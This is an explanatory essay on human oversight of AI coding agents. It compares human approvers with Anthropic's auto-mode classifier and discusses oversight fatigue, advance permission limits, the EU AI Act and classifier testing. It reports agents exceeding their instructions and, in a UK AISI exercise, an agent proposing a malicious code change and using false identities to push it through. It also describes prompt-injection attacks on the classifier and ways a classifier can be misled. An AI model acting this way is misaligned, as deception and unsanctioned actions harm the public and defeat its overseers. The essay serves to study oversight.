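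Anthropic compared the testers with *auto mode*, which replaces the human approver with a classifier, an AI model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable. Anthropic gives the totals and the number of commands that only one of the two stopped. The other figures were calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
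| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the classifier could block a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. That hit rate is 76 percentage points higher than the person's alone and 0.6 points higher than the classifier's alone.

The person adds even less to the classifier than one would expect from the 13.6% catch rate. At that rate, testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, but they caught six. Commands that got past the classifier probably looked more innocent to people too.

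Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length. The testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the others, for example by working faster, so repetition may not explain the whole drop. Fatigue within the session also does not explain most of the misses, since testers already missed about 83% of the dangerous commands near the start. In the vigilance experiments that followed Mackworth's, even the lower detection curves stayed above 50%. Perhaps the testers had formed the habit of approving commands long before they joined the study.

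With such a low hit rate, stopping a dangerous command takes a lot of time. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and reviewers catch 13.6% of those, they have to answer about 7,400 prompts for each one they stop, which takes around ten hours at five seconds a prompt. Few people would choose to do this, though it might be worthwhile if the command would have wiped a company's customer records.

In an earlier test on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the classifier's false override rate was 0.4%. Anthropic says these mistakes usually do little harm because the agent receives the refusal and looks for another way to do the task.

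### How far to trust the result

The testers had no project of their own at risk, and people may be more careful with a database they depend on. But people who know they are being evaluated also have a reason to be careful. To match the classifier, users on real projects would have to catch dangerous commands at over six times the testers' rate. The experiment also used "clearly dangerous" commands, so it does not show how well people or the classifier would catch subtler ones.

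Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, using only accounts that had opted in to such use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a live service's database.

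These field figures are weaker evidence. Users were not assigned to a mode at random, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages depend on what the monitoring flags. If it flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the harmful share would look smaller there even if auto mode were no safer. Errors in the model's grading could also have affected the two groups differently.

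Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when agents can run for longer without interruption, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the experiment. However, only a large bias could reverse a gap of 75 percentage points.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. It still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that a live service runs on. The experiment did not test that kind of review. Someone who examines three such changes a week and knows that each one matters is better placed to spot problems than someone facing a fiftieth prompt, but a company that relies on such reviews should still measure what its reviewers catch.

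### How oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues sum up the problem as "oversight degrades the overseer". To supervise an agent well, a person needs to pay attention, keep track of what it is doing, and know the underlying work. Constant approvals wear out their attention, and because the agent does the work, they also lose track of the details and get less practice. Bainbridge described this irony in control rooms in 1983, and it now applies to office software. Even experienced developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passes its tests.

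The paper also describes a danger that Bainbridge's operators did not face. Developers can use people's approvals to train the next version of an agent. If a tired user approves a confident, easily skimmed summary and the developer counts the approval as a success, training will favour more summaries like it, and the next tired user will find it even easier to approve without thinking.

Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and do not show that it has happened. Their evidence that people lose skill comes largely from self-reports and from other kinds of work, including essay writing. Anthropic's experiment is consistent with the claim about attention but did not follow anyone long enough to test the claim about skill.

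They propose six groups of remedies:

| Remedy | Example |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation |
| Decision design | The agent finishes a unit of work, then presents all the changes together |
| Behavioural monitoring | Software tracks whether users spend less time on each review while approving just as often |
| Training and exercises | Programmers regularly do the work without the agent |
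| Workload and scheduling | Overseers take enforced breaks and rotate between tasks |
| Role design | The person who approves the work does not benefit from approving it |

Asking users to make fewer, larger decisions looks promising, because they push back much more often on plans than on single commands. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of code changes were also less likely to approve several risky types of action without scrutiny. But users review a batch of changes after the agent has made them, so batch review works only for reversible changes.

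The other remedies have drawbacks too. In Buçinca's experiment on meals, people disliked the designs that most reduced their over-reliance. Monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and a reviewer who knows software is timing them can leave each prompt open for longer. A programmer who works alone cannot hand approval to somebody with less of a stake in the outcome.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent's user has to authorise actions while a plan is already under way. People do seem to be adapting, but by relying more on stopping the agent than on reading approval prompts carefully. Usage records cited by Wu and colleagues show that experienced Claude Code users more often turn on automatic approval and more often interrupt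 the agent. This could be an improvement if they watch at the right moments, but it will not help when a single command does the damage.

### Setting limits before the agent starts

People who cannot review every action can still decide beforehand what an agent may do. Baum, Kiener and colleagues call this *anticipatory oversight* in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026). Their example is an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for a professor who leads a research group. Having to approve each reply would defeat the purpose of using the agent.

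Before the agent starts, the professor writes down four kinds of instruction:

- *Purposes*: answer routine messages and arrange meetings.
- *Boundaries*: never send unpublished manuscripts outside the group.
- *Considerations*: supervising students matters, even when their requests arrive at short notice.
- *Escalation triggers*: ask the professor about any message that the agent is unsure how to classify.

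Afterwards the professor inspects the record and revises the instructions. Suppose the agent declined 20 meetings in a week, most of them with students, and each for a sensible reason such as a full calendar. Someone approving the refusals one at a time would have seen nothing wrong with any of them. The professor can see the pattern only in the record, and can then reserve time for students.

This approach relies more on three of Sheridan's five supervisory functions (planning, teaching and learning) and less on monitoring, the one people do worst. Baum and colleagues would keep monitoring, with escalation triggers to bring the person back in. But their account is philosophical, not experimental. The approach also works best where early mistakes are tolerable, because the professor learns about the neglected students only after the agent has turned them away.

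An experiment published in August 2026 suggests that people may not decide much in advance with such limits. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a professional software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved actions one at a time, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and opening private information.

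Participants who set rules blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions. The rate was 20 percentage points higher with individual approval and 14.5 points higher with the automated reviewer. Participants who set rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent was running. They then approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. Yan cannot say exactly why they approved so many, because the three designs differed in several ways. A limit replaces a prompt only if it settles the decision in advance, as "never" does.

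Participants in this study who were asked to approve each action stopped about 60% of the excessive ones, far more than the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers stopped. But the study's participants answered only 18 prompts about everyday actions, and more than a third of those actions were excessive. People catch common faults more easily than rare ones, so neither figure is a general measure of how well people supervise agents.

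### Can anyone stop an agent in time?

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the rule on human oversight, was written with more easily supervised systems in mind. In their view, it assumes that a person can follow what a system is doing as it happens, and that someone can halt or reverse it. An agent may work too fast for a person to follow, especially if it delegates tasks to other agents.

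Stopping an agent can also be difficult. An automatic shutdown works only if someone has foreseen what should trigger it. Reversing an agent's work requires a safe earlier state to return to, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a database might leave the database in a worse condition than letting the agent finish.

Gardhouse and colleagues also find the duties of deployers too weak. In their reading, the Act does not clearly require a deployer to implement the complex oversight measures that a provider specifies. A regulator might disagree, since deployers must follow the provider's instructions. Article 14 would apply to an agent that sorts job applications, which is a high-risk use, but probably not to one that helps build a shop's website.

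Limits set in advance avoid part of this difficulty, because nobody needs to reverse an action that the agent could not take. Baum and colleagues think anticipatory oversight is arguably compatible with Article 14. A regulator would still have to decide whether setting limits beforehand and inspecting afterwards counts as effective oversight while the system is in use.

### A reviewer who caught an agent

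In July 2026 a person stopped an agent that its own operators had not been watching closely. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was running a cybersecurity exercise with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found that agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent proposed a malicious change to a public software project and used false identities to press for its approval, but a human reviewer rejected the change.

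Reuters (2026) identified the person who raised the alarm as Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student who had found the project while building his portfolio. When he posted a warning, the agent used accounts it controlled to insist that he was wrong. Demir began to doubt himself, but he checked with a chatbot and stood by his warning. The project's creator then rejected the change.

Demir had several advantages that a user facing a permission prompt usually lacks. He had time to study a single proposal, and the project would not change until its creator accepted that proposal. He had not asked for the change, so he had no task waiting on its approval. In Mitchell and colleagues' terms, the roles of user and overseer were separate.

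Luck helped too, since nobody had assigned Demir to look. As with Petrov, one correct call is weak evidence of how often such reviewers succeed. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's staff discovered it on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual data traffic, and shut down all the runs within an hour. AISI now plans to limit internet access more tightly and to use monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions during a run.

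### Who checks the classifier?

A classifier that approves actions in place of the user also makes mistakes. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A user approving the command themselves would know this, but only if they read it.

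To keep the agent from influencing its checker, Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might make a bad action sound reasonable. A quick filter on its own missed 6.6% of excessive actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding a slower second check of whatever the filter flags cut the share of ordinary actions blocked to 0.4%, but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic therefore chose how much danger to accept in return for fewer interruptions, which users used to decide themselves each time they were asked to approve an action.

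A classifier is at least easier to test than a person, who would tire or become suspicious if given thousands of planted faults. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's classifier with synthetic examples, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) also stress-tested auto mode.

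Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried 720 times to hijack Claude models in auto mode with instructions hidden in the material they read, and never succeeded. This is only weak evidence that the classifier works, because such attacks succeeded just 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models even with permission checks bypassed.

Users cannot easily check the classifier. They can see what it blocks, but an action that it wrongly allows goes ahead without a prompt, and they may not find out until something breaks. Anthropic can look for these errors across many sessions, but it has a commercial interest in the results. Outside testers have less of a commercial interest, but they need to repeat their tests whenever the classifier changes, because a new flaw could affect every user at once.

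As a last resort, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The user then has to judge an agent that keeps attempting actions the classifier blocks, perhaps after hours without reading any of its commands.
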